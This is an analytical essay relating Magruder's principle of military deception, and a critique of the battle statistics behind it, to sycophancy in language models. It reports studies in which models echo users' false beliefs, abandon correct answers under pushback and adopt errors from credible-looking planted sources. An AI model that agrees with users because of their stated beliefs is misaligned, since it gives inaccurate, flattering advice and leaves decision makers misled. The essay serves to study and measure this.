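# Magruder's principle and the tendency of language models to affirm what their users already believe

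## A deceiver, a leader and an AI advisor

Magruder's principle is a maxim of military deception which holds that it is generally easier to get an opponent to keep an existing belief than to change that belief with false evidence. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, often endorse what a user believes because the user believes it, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The two subjects become relevant to each other when a leader whom someone is trying to deceive asks a language model for advice.

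Suppose a defence minister is 80 percent sure that an attack will come in the north. The enemy plans to attack in the south and wants the minister to keep expecting the north, because brigades waiting there can't defend the south. The minister gives a language model the latest intelligence reports, mentions expecting a northern attack, and asks for an assessment. The enemy may have to deceive the model too, unless the model will simply repeat the minister's belief.

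In this case the enemy is the deceiver, the minister is the leader (the principal, in theoretical writing) and the model is the advisor. A minister who consults an advisor hopes for a second opinion, and a deceiver ordinarily has to worry that this opinion will be right. If the advisor only repeats the minister's own view, the deceiver needs to fool only the minister.

### What goes into the advisor's answer

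A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The text it starts from is called the prompt. The minister's prompt would contain the question, the remark about the north, the intelligence reports, standing instructions from whoever runs the system, and perhaps the earlier part of the conversation. Some systems also search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. Labels may mark which words come from the user and which from a document, but the model receives all of it as text, and any of it can change the answer.

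*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses the term "in-context updating" for a model's revision of the answer it would have given from its training alone in light of what the prompt contains. Mostly this is what a user wants, and an advisor that ignored the intelligence reports would be useless. It becomes a problem when the minister's opinion, given without evidence, changes the answer more than it should.

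A model acquires its behaviour in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives it much of its knowledge, including of geography and armies. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In preference tuning, people or a model of their judgements compare alternative answers, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes a growing share of progress since late 2024 to a newer method, rewarding models for completing tasks such as solving a mathematics problem.

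Preference tuning is the training stage that deserves the most attention, because people may well prefer answers that agree with them. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF.

### How far evidence should move a belief

To say that an opinion moved an answer "too far", one needs some idea of how far would have been right. Probability theory has a standard rule for this, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. At 80 percent, the minister's odds on the north are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. Any piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then comes down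 to a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft photographs bridging equipment near the southern border, a sight four times as likely if the attack is coming in the south as if it is coming in the north. The likelihood ratio for the claim "the attack will come in the north" is then 1/4. Multiplying the minister's earlier odds of 4 to 1 by 1/4 gives 1 to 1, so the minister should now give the north a 50 percent chance. Even this fairly strong evidence doesn't make the south more likely than the north, which helps explain why a deceiver would rather work with an opponent's beliefs than against them.

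Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose an advisor answers "north" whenever the minister has said "north", regardless of where the attack will come from. Its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the minister should stay 80 percent confident after hearing it, however well argued it is.

This applies even if a language model doesn't do the multiplication. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted, and they cite work in which models' responses often depart from it. They also point out that the quantities the rule needs are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. The minister has the same problem, since nobody can show that the photograph's ratio is 4 rather than 3.

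### Echo or misled advisor

Suppose that the advisor says the attack will come in the north. It is wrong, and the answer alone does not reveal why.

The advisor's answer may be an echo, given as north because the minister said north. Alternatively, the deceiver's false evidence may have misled the advisor. If satellite photographs show dummy tanks on the northern border and the file contains a double agent's report, an advisor that knows nothing of the minister's opinion can still answer north.

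To mislead the advisor, the deceiver has to get false evidence into the file, and that evidence has to hold up against everything else there. An echo takes no work beyond whatever kept the minister believing in the north, so only echoes support the idea that deceiving the leader is enough. Even many cases of models misled by forged documents would not support it, because in each one somebody had to deceive the model. In practice, one ruse can cause both failures, because the dummy tanks that reassure the minister may also be reported in the advisor's file.

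There is a simple test that separates them. Open a new conversation, supply the same evidence and the same question, and leave out the minister's belief. If the advisor now says south, its earlier agreement was an echo. If it still says north, and just as confidently, the minister's belief was making no difference and the fault lies in the evidence or in how the model handles it. (The test cannot tell a forged report from a genuine one that happens to point the wrong way. For that, someone has to investigate the report.)

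The result will often be mixed. An advisor might put the north at 85 percent when the prompt includes the minister's view and at 60 percent when it does not. The 25-point difference is echo, and any remaining lean towards the north has another source. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, a careful tester would also repeat both versions many times and compare the averages.

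Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, base their definition of sycophancy on this comparison. They do not count agreement as sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer without the stated belief. They took more than 8,000 multiple-choice items in which a user voices an opinion, removed the opinion from a copy of each, and measured how far the opinion shifted the model's preference towards the option that agrees with it. A shift of zero means that the opinion made no difference, even if the model and the user agree.

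A minister's opinion is harder to remove from a prompt than an opinion attached to a multiple-choice question. The question "How many brigades will they send north?" assumes that brigades will go north without saying so. If the system stores past sessions, a conversation from last week may also contain the belief. The staff who assemble the file know what the minister expects and may unintentionally pick the reports that fit. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, similarly writes in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a chatbot gets only one user's side of a situation, and that users control, consciously or not, what they share. If the selection of reports reflects the belief, deleting one sentence from the prompt will not remove it, and the tester has to go back to the full set of reports.

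The opposite mistake is to remove too much. If the minister says "I expect the north, because our source in their general staff reported it", only the expectation should be removed, because the source's report is evidence. The expectation may itself carry some information, for instance when it rests on briefings that nobody put in the file, so it would be sensible for an advisor to give it a little weight. The test measures how much the minister's belief changed the answer, but whether it should have changed the answer that much depends on what the minister knows that the advisor does not.

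Both failures occur in current models, at least on questions with known answers. Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly on their own. They then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, attributed either to the user ("I believe the answer is...") or to a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models often echoed the user's error, and they adopted the same error far more often when it came from a credible-looking source, as a misled advisor would.

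But the models differed greatly. In a wider comparison that also included correct suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 98 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21 and 27 percent of the time. A deceiver would therefore benefit from knowing which model the minister uses. The model that echoed the user more readily was also easier to mislead, so a model that resists one failure may also resist the other.

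Exam questions probably understate the minister's difficulty, because a model can learn the answer to a chemistry question in training but not where next month's attack will come. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) has some evidence on what happens when a model is unsure. The study compared three Chinese models' answers with and without a user's incorrect belief, and all three produced wrong answers that matched the belief. With reasoning mode on, initially uncertain answers changed to the user's error at rates of up to 56.1 percent for Qwen and 39.8 percent for Doubao. The study also tracked correct answers that became uncertain. That change would be a serious loss for the minister too, because an advisor that would have warned of an attack from the south would say only that the picture is unclear, and would no longer contradict the minister's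 belief.

### Governments that already use such advisors

The minister is invented, but government offices already use AI advisors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that 1.7 million people in a workforce of about 3 million had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, by 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to it. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes the department as saying that its version of ChatGPT supports unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration.

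Intelligence agencies have begun to use AI for work closer to the minister's question. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also described planned AI tools that would help analysts draft key judgments, the sentences of an assessment that a busy minister is most likely to read, but he insisted that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

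Russia's defence ministry also has a language model. Kommersant's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026), published on 24 November, reports, citing a deputy defence minister, that more than 2,000 users in over 35 central command bodies have access to it. For now the model helps them search regulations, summarise what they find and prepare short briefs.

Most of this is office work, and none of these accounts describes a minister asking a model where the enemy will attack. The closest public example is probably Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who said that "Chat and I are really close lately." Burke, who quotes the remark in Small Wars Journal, reports that Taylor spoke of using the chatbot to help predict logistical shortfalls and make personal decisions, and that he encouraged subordinates to do the same. Burke thinks senior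 Army leaders now have a "yes man" on call at any hour.

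## Magruder's principle: its source and the battle record behind it

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* is a research paper that the CIA's Office of Research and Development issued in April 1980. It collects rules of thumb about military deception and compares some of them with a database of twentieth-century battles. The paper presents the maxims as hypotheses, and some of them come from folklore, as the title suggests.

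Magruder's principle has two parts in the paper. The first is that maintaining a belief is "generally easier" than changing it with "notional" evidence, which is military language for evidence invented to deceive. The second is advice that a planner may do better by looking for ways to exploit what the opponent already believes than by trying to alter it.

The principle therefore applies to the choice of plan as well as the choice of tricks. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, describes two options. A commander can attack where the enemy expects an attack and use deception to shift that expectation, or attack somewhere else and use deception to maintain it. The minister's enemy could attack in the north after persuading the minister to expect an attack in the south, but the principle recommends attacking in the south while the minister still expects an attack in the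 north.

Heuer's version is stronger than the CIA paper's. Arguing mainly from experimental psychology, he says it is "far easier" to reinforce a belief than to change it, and that deceptions that reinforce beliefs "seldom fail". The CIA paper's wording, "generally easier", would still be true if reinforcing a belief often failed or if changing one usually worked.

### How a Confederate general got the credit

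John Bankhead Magruder was a Confederate general in the American Civil War. The CIA paper traces the principle's name to Ronald Lewin, a British military historian. Drawing on the Civil War historian Bruce Catton, Lewin credited Magruder with a deception at the battle of Gaines's Mill in June 1862. At the time, George McClellan's Union army was close to Richmond, the Confederate capital, and the Chickahominy River divided the army.

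According to American Heritage, Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, had perhaps 75,000 men and left between 20,000 and 25,000 of them south of the river to hold three times their number. He took the rest across to attack McClellan's right wing. If McClellan had noticed how thin this force south of the river was, he could have broken through it. Magruder commanded much of that force and kept it busy and visible, and McClellan did not attack. McClellan already believed that the Confederates outnumbered him, so the display only had to match that belief.

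It is less clear that the idea was Magruder's. The CIA paper notes that other accounts credit Lee or Stonewall Jackson, and American Heritage attributes the whole scheme to Lee. Magruder was also good at publicity. According to the American National Biography's *John Bankhead Magruder*, he played almost no part in the Confederate success at Big Bethel in 1861 but promoted it as a decisive battle, and the newspapers praised him lavishly.

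Magruder deserves more personal credit for an earlier episode. In April 1862 he was defending the lower Virginia Peninsula, around Yorktown, also against McClellan. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, describes a thirteen-mile line with only fifteen guns and barely sixty rounds for each. Magruder filled the gaps with "Quaker guns", logs made to look like cannon, and mixed them with the real ones. McClellan had 67,000 men at hand and could have overrun the defenders, but he stopped.

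It is unclear whether the logs stopped McClellan. Magruder had also built real earthworks and dammed streams to flood the ground. In the comments on *On The March* (2022), an Emerging Civil War article about the episode, one reader says that Union maps showed the Warwick River running alongside McClellan's route when it actually ran across it. Another denies that Magruder deceived McClellan at Yorktown or even tried to, and argues that the standard history supports the story with little more than two officers' descriptions of one regiment changing position. Readers' comments are weak evidence, but a cautious general facing flooded ground and a misplaced river had reasons to halt besides the logs. Heuer concedes that it is hard to show that any particular misjudgment in history came mainly from a psychological bias.

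### From hypothesis to doctrine

The maxim soon passed into US Army doctrine. Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, traces the Army's deception manuals through the twentieth century. In 1978, after two decades of keeping its detailed guidance classified, the Army published an unclassified manual, FM 90-2. It rewrote the manual in 1988, and Monroe considers that edition the strongest treatment of deception in the Army doctrine he could access.

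The 1988 edition of the US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1* lists Magruder's principle among ten maxims. The principle's wording is close to the CIA paper's and includes the same phrase, "notional evidence". According to the chapter, some of the maxims have historical support, some come from social science or game theory, and others are anecdotal and "generally untested in the formal sense".

The Army, however, claimed much more for Magruder's principle. The CIA paper had treated its historical data as suggestive, but the Army manual described the same data as "ample historical evidence to confirm the truth" of the principle. A soldier who read only the manual would not have known that the maxim began as a hypothesis.

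The Army is also careless with the CIA's result on false alarms, which can dull a victim's reactions before a real attack. The chapter first gives the rate of surprise as 92 percent when deceivers combined false alarms with other deception, then a few lines later as 100 percent, in 23 cases, without explaining the difference. This is a reason for caution when quoting the battle data from the manual.

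In 1997 the Army rescinded FM 90-2 without replacing it, saying it "no longer represents valid Army doctrine". Monroe was still complaining of the gap fifteen years later. The principle returned in the US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), which credits the CIA paper as the origin of its deception maxims. It keeps the main example, the Normandy landings, and explains the name by McClellan's advance on Richmond. Its discussion of the principle replaces the battle statistics with a psychological explanation, that people resist giving up their opinions and look for information that supports them.

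In its 2019 manual, the US Army also distinguishes deceptions that make an enemy less certain from those that make an enemy more certain of something false. It places the reinforcement of existing beliefs in the second group and warns that these deceptions are harder to plan, because they require comprehensive information about the enemy's processes and intelligence systems. So "easier" in Magruder's principle has to mean easier to get accepted. The preparation may well be harder, since a deceiver must know what the enemy believes in order to reinforce it.

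### Normandy, and the divisions that did not exist

In 1944 the Allies knew what Hitler expected because they were reading enciphered German signals, a source they called Ultra. He and almost all of his senior military advisers thought the invasion of France would most likely come in the Pas-de-Calais, where the sea crossing from England is shortest and Allied aircraft could give the best cover. According to the 2019 manual, such an invasion would also have been the reverse of Germany's own plan for invading England in 1940. The Allies chose to land in Normandy and built their deception around Calais.

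The deception plan had to sustain the German belief that the main attack would come at Calais, even after Allied troops landed in Normandy on 6 June. It therefore presented Normandy as a diversion. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks afterwards, when those forces might have helped to drive the Allies out of Normandy.

This is why Normandy became the standard illustration of Magruder's principle, and it is a good one where the landing place is concerned. But a second attack needed a second army, and the Allies had none to spare, so they invented one. They put General George Patton in command of a largely fictitious army group in south-east England, which the Publishers Weekly review of *Victory and Deceit*, a popular history of military trickery, calls a "phantom army". Dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents made it look real.

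The Germans had no earlier belief in those divisions to maintain. The Allies had to create it with notional evidence, which the principle treats as the harder method, and they succeeded. The principle can still be defended on the grounds that the new belief supported the old one, since someone who already expects an attack at Calais will not find it odd that an army is gathering opposite Calais. That seems right, but it weakens the contrast between keeping a belief and changing one, because the Allies sustained one false belief by planting another. Magruder's log guns did something similar on a small scale, supplying false details to a general who already believed in a large enemy.

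The minister's enemy could therefore have to do a lot of work to keep the minister looking north, perhaps even inventing whole brigades.

The double agents provide a clearer case of a belief that persisted despite contrary evidence. Heuer retells an episode from John Masterman, who chaired the British committee that supervised these agents. The British tried to discredit one German spy whom they had secretly turned, hoping to make the others look more trustworthy. They had him behave more and more blatantly, but the Germans still refused to think him disloyal. The British failed to replace a false belief with a true one even though they controlled all the evidence.

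Some cases count against the principle. Before the battle of Alam el Halfa in Egypt in 1942, the British forged a map of the kind armies used to judge how fast vehicles could cross the desert. It showed rough ground on the route around the British position and easy ground on the route straight to it. The British left the map in an armoured car for the Germans to capture, and the Germans came straight to Alam el Halfa, over ground that was in fact rough. The US Army counts this as a successful deception. If the Army is right, the forged map helped shape a decision that the Germans might otherwise have made differently.

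### What Whaley counted

Stories like these can support almost any maxim, so the CIA paper draws on a collection of cases. In *Stratagem* (1969), Whaley examined 168 battles from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. Ten years later he expanded the collection to 232 engagements in twenty wars, through 1973, and the paper uses this larger set.

In 131 of the 232 engagements, there was known deception and the coding showed whether it fitted what the victim already believed. It did so in 110. The paper's authors then compared how often the victim was surprised:

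| Deception | Surprise | No surprise | Total | Rate of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the victim's preconceptions | 106 | 4 | 110 | 96% |
| Did not fit them | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |
| All coded cases | 123 | 8 | 131 | 94% |

The first of the table's two separate results is that 110 of the 131 deceptions, or 84 percent, went with the victim's preconceptions. The paper tests this against an even split, in which about 65 would have done so, and 110 is far more than chance would produce.

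But there is no clear reason to expect an even split. The 84 percent figure would be remarkable if only one in ten possible ruses fit what an enemy believes, but ordinary if eight in ten did. Nobody counted the ruses that planners might have chosen, so we can't know which is closer to the truth.

Even with a better baseline, the 84 percent figure would only show what planners like to do. The Army's 1988 manual treats it this way at one point, citing it as support for the view that past planners believed in the principle. Planners may have had good reasons for the habit, but its frequency does not show how well it worked.

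The other result, 96 percent against 81 percent, is closer to what the principle claims. A chi-square test is the usual way to check whether such a difference could be due to chance. It measures how far a table departs from what would be expected if its rows and columns were unrelated. Eight of the 131 deceptions failed to produce surprise. Four of those eight were among the 21 deceptions that did not fit preconceptions, compared with about 1.3 expected if fit made no difference.

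The reported chi-square is 4.86. For a table of this size, researchers conventionally treat values above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance, because they would occur only about one time in twenty if the rows and columns were unrelated. The reported figure includes a standard correction for small numbers, without which it would be 7.30. Since the test is unreliable when an expected count is as low as 1.3, it is safer to calculate the probability directly. If the eight failures had fallen at random among the 131 cases, four or more would have landed among the 21 about 2.3 percent of the time. So the paper's arithmetic is correct, and the difference would be fairly surprising if it were due to chance, provided that the 131 cases are a fair collection and were all coded correctly.

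### How little it takes to change the result

The result of the second comparison depends on eight failures, four in each row. If a historian reclassified one of the lower row's failures as a deception that had fitted the victim's preconceptions, the rates would become 95 and 85 percent, and the chi-square would fall from 4.86 to 1.68, well below the conventional threshold for significance. Adding one overlooked failure to the upper row instead would lower the chi-square to 3.81, also below the threshold.

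Such a change in coding is easy to imagine, because someone has to decide, often decades later, what a commander believed before a battle, and that person usually knows how the battle went. It is natural to explain a successful ruse by the victim's preconceptions, and to infer from a failed one that the victim believed something else. A coder who reasoned this way, even occasionally, would move failures from the upper row to the lower one and so produce the pattern that the principle predicts.

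The table may also omit some failures. The CIA paper acknowledges that its data leave out deceptions that never led to a battle. A commander who saw that a ruse had failed might call off the attack, and the attempt would not appear in the data. If 15 deceptions that fitted the victim's beliefs failed and went unrecorded in this way, the true rate of surprise for such deceptions would be 106 out of 125, or 85 percent, close to the 81 percent in the other row. With 21 unrecorded failures, both rates would be 81 percent.

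The number 15 is only an illustration, and it assumes a lot, because historians would have had to miss 15 such failures while recording four. Missing failures might also mean that the advantage is larger than the table shows. If half of the failures in each row had gone unrecorded, the true rates would be 93 and 68 percent, a wider gap than the reported one. The gap narrows only if failures are disproportionately missing from the upper row, and nobody knows whether they are. The calculation does show that the 96 percent can't tell someone about to try such a deception how often it will work.

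Whaley's account of his method gives another reason to distrust the high rates. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint of *Stratagem*, he recalls that only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. Halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This was a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it would have missed ruses that fooled nobody. A collection built partly this way will contain too many successes, whatever the victims believed.

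Heuer describes the same tendency among historians generally. He writes that deception attracts their attention and the public's, while its absence from an operation does not, and that people remember successful deceptions more easily. He makes this point to explain why analysts may think deception is more common than it is, but it also applies to any database compiled from what historians chose to write about.

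Whaley's original 1969 collection of 168 battles included 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception, which he took to be all or nearly all of those in the wars he covered. The other 100 were selected examples, 47 of them tactical cases and 53 of them battles with neither surprise nor deception. Because he had not drawn the examples at random, he warned that they were not statistical samples, and he deliberately avoided the techniques of mathematical statistics. The CIA paper's chi-square test uses a later version of the collection for the kind of statistical inference Whaley had avoided with the first.

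In 2007 he also called his scale for measuring surprise crude and argued that surprise is probably never complete or wholly absent, since both sides in any battle meet something they did not expect. The table records surprise only as yes or no. With only eight cases under "no", moving the threshold slightly could alter the result as much as a coding error would.

### Would the victim have been surprised anyway?

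The comparison has another weakness that better coding would not fix. The table covers only cases in which someone deceived the victim, so it does not show what would have happened to the same victim without the deception. This matters most for the upper row, because a commander who already expects the attack in the wrong place is likely to be surprised whether or not an enemy encourages the mistake.

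During the Normandy campaign, the Allies also pretended to threaten Norway to try to keep German troops there. Ultra intercepts showed no major movement of troops out of Norway up to D-Day and beyond. The deceivers took this as proof of success, although the intercepts did not show why the troops had stayed. According to the Army's 1988 manual, Hitler kept them there because he regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny", and the British deception had nothing to do with it.

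We cannot tell from the table how many of the 106 successes in the upper row are like Norway. To find out, we would need to know how often surprise occurred in battles where a commander held a false belief and the enemy did nothing to support it. The 53 battles without surprise or deception in the 1969 study cannot provide this figure, because Whaley chose them for having no surprise.

If the false belief would have lasted without help, the deceiver can save the expense of dummy tanks. But this also weakens the evidence, because the table may credit deceivers with successes that came from their victims' own mistakes.

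The principle is also a claim about ease, but the table records only whether a deception achieved surprise. A deception that took three double agents and a fictitious army group counts the same as one that took a single forged map. Whaley did record something closer to effort, how many kinds of channel each deceiver used to pass on the false story, but the comparison between the two rows doesn't use it. In the lower row, deceivers who went against their victims' preconceptions still achieved surprise in 17 of 21 cases.

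### Later work on the same battles

In 2007 Whaley knew of only three substantial analyses that his book had inspired, and of no true attempt to replicate it. William Harris wrote the first, a detailed critique for the RAND Corporation, in 1973, seven years before the CIA paper. In 1982 Ronald Sherwin analysed the 93 strategic deceptions in the enlarged database, and in 1985 John Van Vleet analysed the tactical ones in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Sherwin and Van Vleet reworked data that Whaley had collected and coded, so they could not show whether another researcher, starting from the historical sources, would have found the same battles and classified them the same way.

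Whaley hoped that others would refine or reject his theory. His list of research priorities starts with new case studies from more recent wars, including the Iran-Iraq War, the Gulf War and the war in Iraq that began in 2003.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Martin (2008), in *Military Deception Reconsidered*, another thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, attributes to Whaley the view that nearly all deceptions have succeeded and that "there have been no failures". The source is a remark by a member of the school's faculty, but Whaley's database has at least eight deceptions that produced no surprise.

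## Sycophancy in language models: what it is and how it is measured

Researchers who study sycophancy can put the same question to a model thousands of times and change only what the user seems to believe. Historians cannot run a similar experiment on the Normandy landings by changing what the German high command expected. The evidence on sycophancy is therefore much better than Whaley's table, though the figures depend heavily on what each researcher counts as sycophancy.

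*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* has an exact definition. It starts from a set of prompts that each convey a false stance, meaning a mistaken position that the user holds on some question. The user may state the stance outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or only imply it, for instance by asking why so-called experts lie about the climate. A score A, between 0 and 1, records how strongly an answer endorses the stance. The model's sycophancy S is then an average of averages:

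S = average over prompts of (average of A over the model's answers to that prompt)

The inner average is there because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. If it endorses the user's error in 3 out of 10 answers to one prompt and in 7 out of 10 answers to another, S for the two prompts is 0.5.

Using only false stances suits the minister's case, since a deceiver cares whether the advisor agrees only when the leader is wrong. It also requires whoever assembles the prompts to know which stances are false.

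### Ignorance and politeness

A model may endorse a false belief because it has the same fact wrong. S alone can't separate this from sycophancy, because A records the agreement and not the reason for it. Comparing the model's answers with and without the user's belief, the same comparison that reveals an echo, can separate them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) also uses this comparison. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief on 40 questions out of 100, and gives the same wrong answer to 15 of them when nobody has mentioned a belief. Then S is 0.40, but 15 of those 40 percentage points come from ignorance and the other 25 are echo.

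Politeness is easier to exclude because it doesn't affect A. An advisor that praises the minister's careful thinking and then explains why the attack will come in the south has an A of 0, while one that curtly answers "north" has an A of 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users out of politeness and would give their real answer if the user weren't going to see it. They told models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount either way. So a minister probably can't get an independent view just by having an aide tell the advisor that the minister will never read the reply.

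### When it is reasonable to defer

Sycophancy is harder to measure when the minister's opinion rests on briefings missing from the file, because the opinion then deserves some weight. In principle, Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that ministers with this kind of access are twice as likely to expect an attack in the north when it is coming there as when it isn't. The opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an advisor that starts at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If it moves to 85 percent, it has moved 18 points too far. In practice nobody knows the ratio, and a successful deception lowers it, because the minister will expect the north when the enemy is going south. The advisor can't tell when this has happened.

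Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer is correct. S, by contrast, counts any endorsement of a false stance. An advisor that gave sensible weight to the view of a well-informed but deceived minister, and ended up wrong, would raise S even though it had acted reasonably.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) estimated the excess without knowing the right ratio. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end or whether a culture would accept some behaviour, under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained evidence but nobody's opinion. The second added that a named third person believed the outcome would occur. The third replaced the name with "I", making the opinion the user's own.

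The change from the first condition to the second shows how much weight the model gives to an opinion regardless of whose it is. The change from the second to the third shows how much more weight it gives the opinion because it is the user's, and Atwell and colleagues count this second change as sycophancy. They measure both changes in log odds so that they can add them together.

For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the total shift was 0.398, which would move an estimate from 50 to 60 percent if the scale uses natural logarithms. Of that, 0.323 appeared when a third person held the opinion, and the switch to "I" added only 0.075, enough to move 50 percent to about 52. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, a third person's opinion had no clear effect, while the user's added 1.163, enough to move 50 percent to 76. A test with only the first and last conditions would have made both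 models look sycophantic without showing that about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift had nothing to do with the user. All six of the original models in the comparison, most of them small, shifted at least somewhat more when the opinion was the user's.

However, the third person was only a popular first name picked at random. A minister's opinion on an invasion ought to count for more than a stranger's, and this measure would count the whole difference as sycophancy. It can also understate sycophancy, because a model that gives far too much weight to strangers' opinions will have a high baseline. A fairer control for the minister would attribute the same opinion to someone of similar rank with similar access, perhaps the chief of the general staff.

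Atwell and colleagues' second measure checks a model against its own stated probabilities. They ask the model how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, then use Bayes' rule to calculate what it should conclude. In the earlier example of the bridging equipment, a consistent advisor would go from 80 percent for the north to 50 percent after seeing the photograph. If the model answers 50 percent when nobody gives an opinion, but 65 percent when the minister expects the north, the minister's opinion has introduced an error of 15 points.

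However, sycophancy can cancel another mistake. If an advisor overreacted to the photograph and put the north at 35 percent, the same 15-point push would bring it back to exactly 50. This happened often in the experiments. When GPT-4o-mini already leaned too far towards the outcome the user favoured, the user's opinion increased its error by about 10 percentage points. When it had not leaned far enough, the opinion reduced the error by about as much. The average error hardly changed, so looking only at the average would wrongly suggest that the user's opinion did no damage. This second measure is also strict with ministers, since it gives the user's opinion no weight when calculating the right answer.

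### Three families of test

Most published figures come from simpler tests. Ethan Perez and colleagues published one in 2022 that is still in use. In it, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. For example, the user might say they are a conservative retired teacher and ask whether the government should be larger or smaller. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views. With two options and evenly split users, a model that ignored the user would match about half the time, so a score of 60 percent is only about 10 points above that.

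SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, uses mathematical and medical questions to test whether a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. After a model correctly calculates that a train travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 180 kilometres in three hours, for example, the user might reply that the answer is 200. The rebuttals escalate from plain contradiction to claims of authority, then supporting arguments, then citations. SycEval calls a change "regressive" when the model gives up a right answer and "progressive" when pushback moves it from a wrong answer to a right one, though only regressive changes are clearly a fault.

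Small changes in the pushback can greatly affect how often a model gives up a correct answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat models in earlier studies dropped between 10 and 80 percent of their correct answers under pushback, depending on the model and the wording. In their own experiments on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues also checked how firmly each model had held its answer. When the objection named an alternative, most of the fully trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This looks more like compliance than a change of mind, because a model that treats an objection as evidence would be expected to give up its least firmly held answers first.

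The third family concerns the user's conduct and assumptions. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELEPHANT, a test that builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The test includes posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a lapse and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree branch because a park had no bins. Forum users blamed the person, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park.

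ELEPHANT also scores responses to ordinary requests for advice, partly on whether they accept the assumptions in the question. A longboarder who had taken some bad falls and had nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless. The human reply defended fear as a good ally, but GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless. A minister who asks how many brigades the enemy will send north invites the same mistake, because the question assumes that the enemy will send some.

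Models accepted the user's framing in 90 percent of their answers, compared with 60 percent for people. Accepting a premise is usually normal, so only the 30-point gap suggests excess. The gap was wider for emotional validation, which models offered in 76 percent of answers and people in 22 percent.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran versions of all three tests on three small open models. They were interested in the stage of training at which sycophancy appears, but the scores of the finished models also show how much the result depends on the test:

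| Model | Matches the user's opinion (Perez) | Gives up a correct answer (SycEval) | Affirms or accommodates the user (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 92% | 43% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94% | 68% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 94% | 46% | 74% |

The three models score nearly the same on the opinion test, but on SycEval OLMo gives up correct answers far more often than the other two. The ranking of larger models can even change from one test to another. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic model they tested, while SycEval had found it the most sycophantic.

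Sycophancy may be one name for several different behaviours. Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported agreement with false facts in two open models, and found no consistent evidence that flattery of a user's work or morals relied on the same mechanism. How readily a model excuses littering is therefore weak evidence of how readily it would confirm the minister's mistaken forecast.

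### What the figure of 49 percent means

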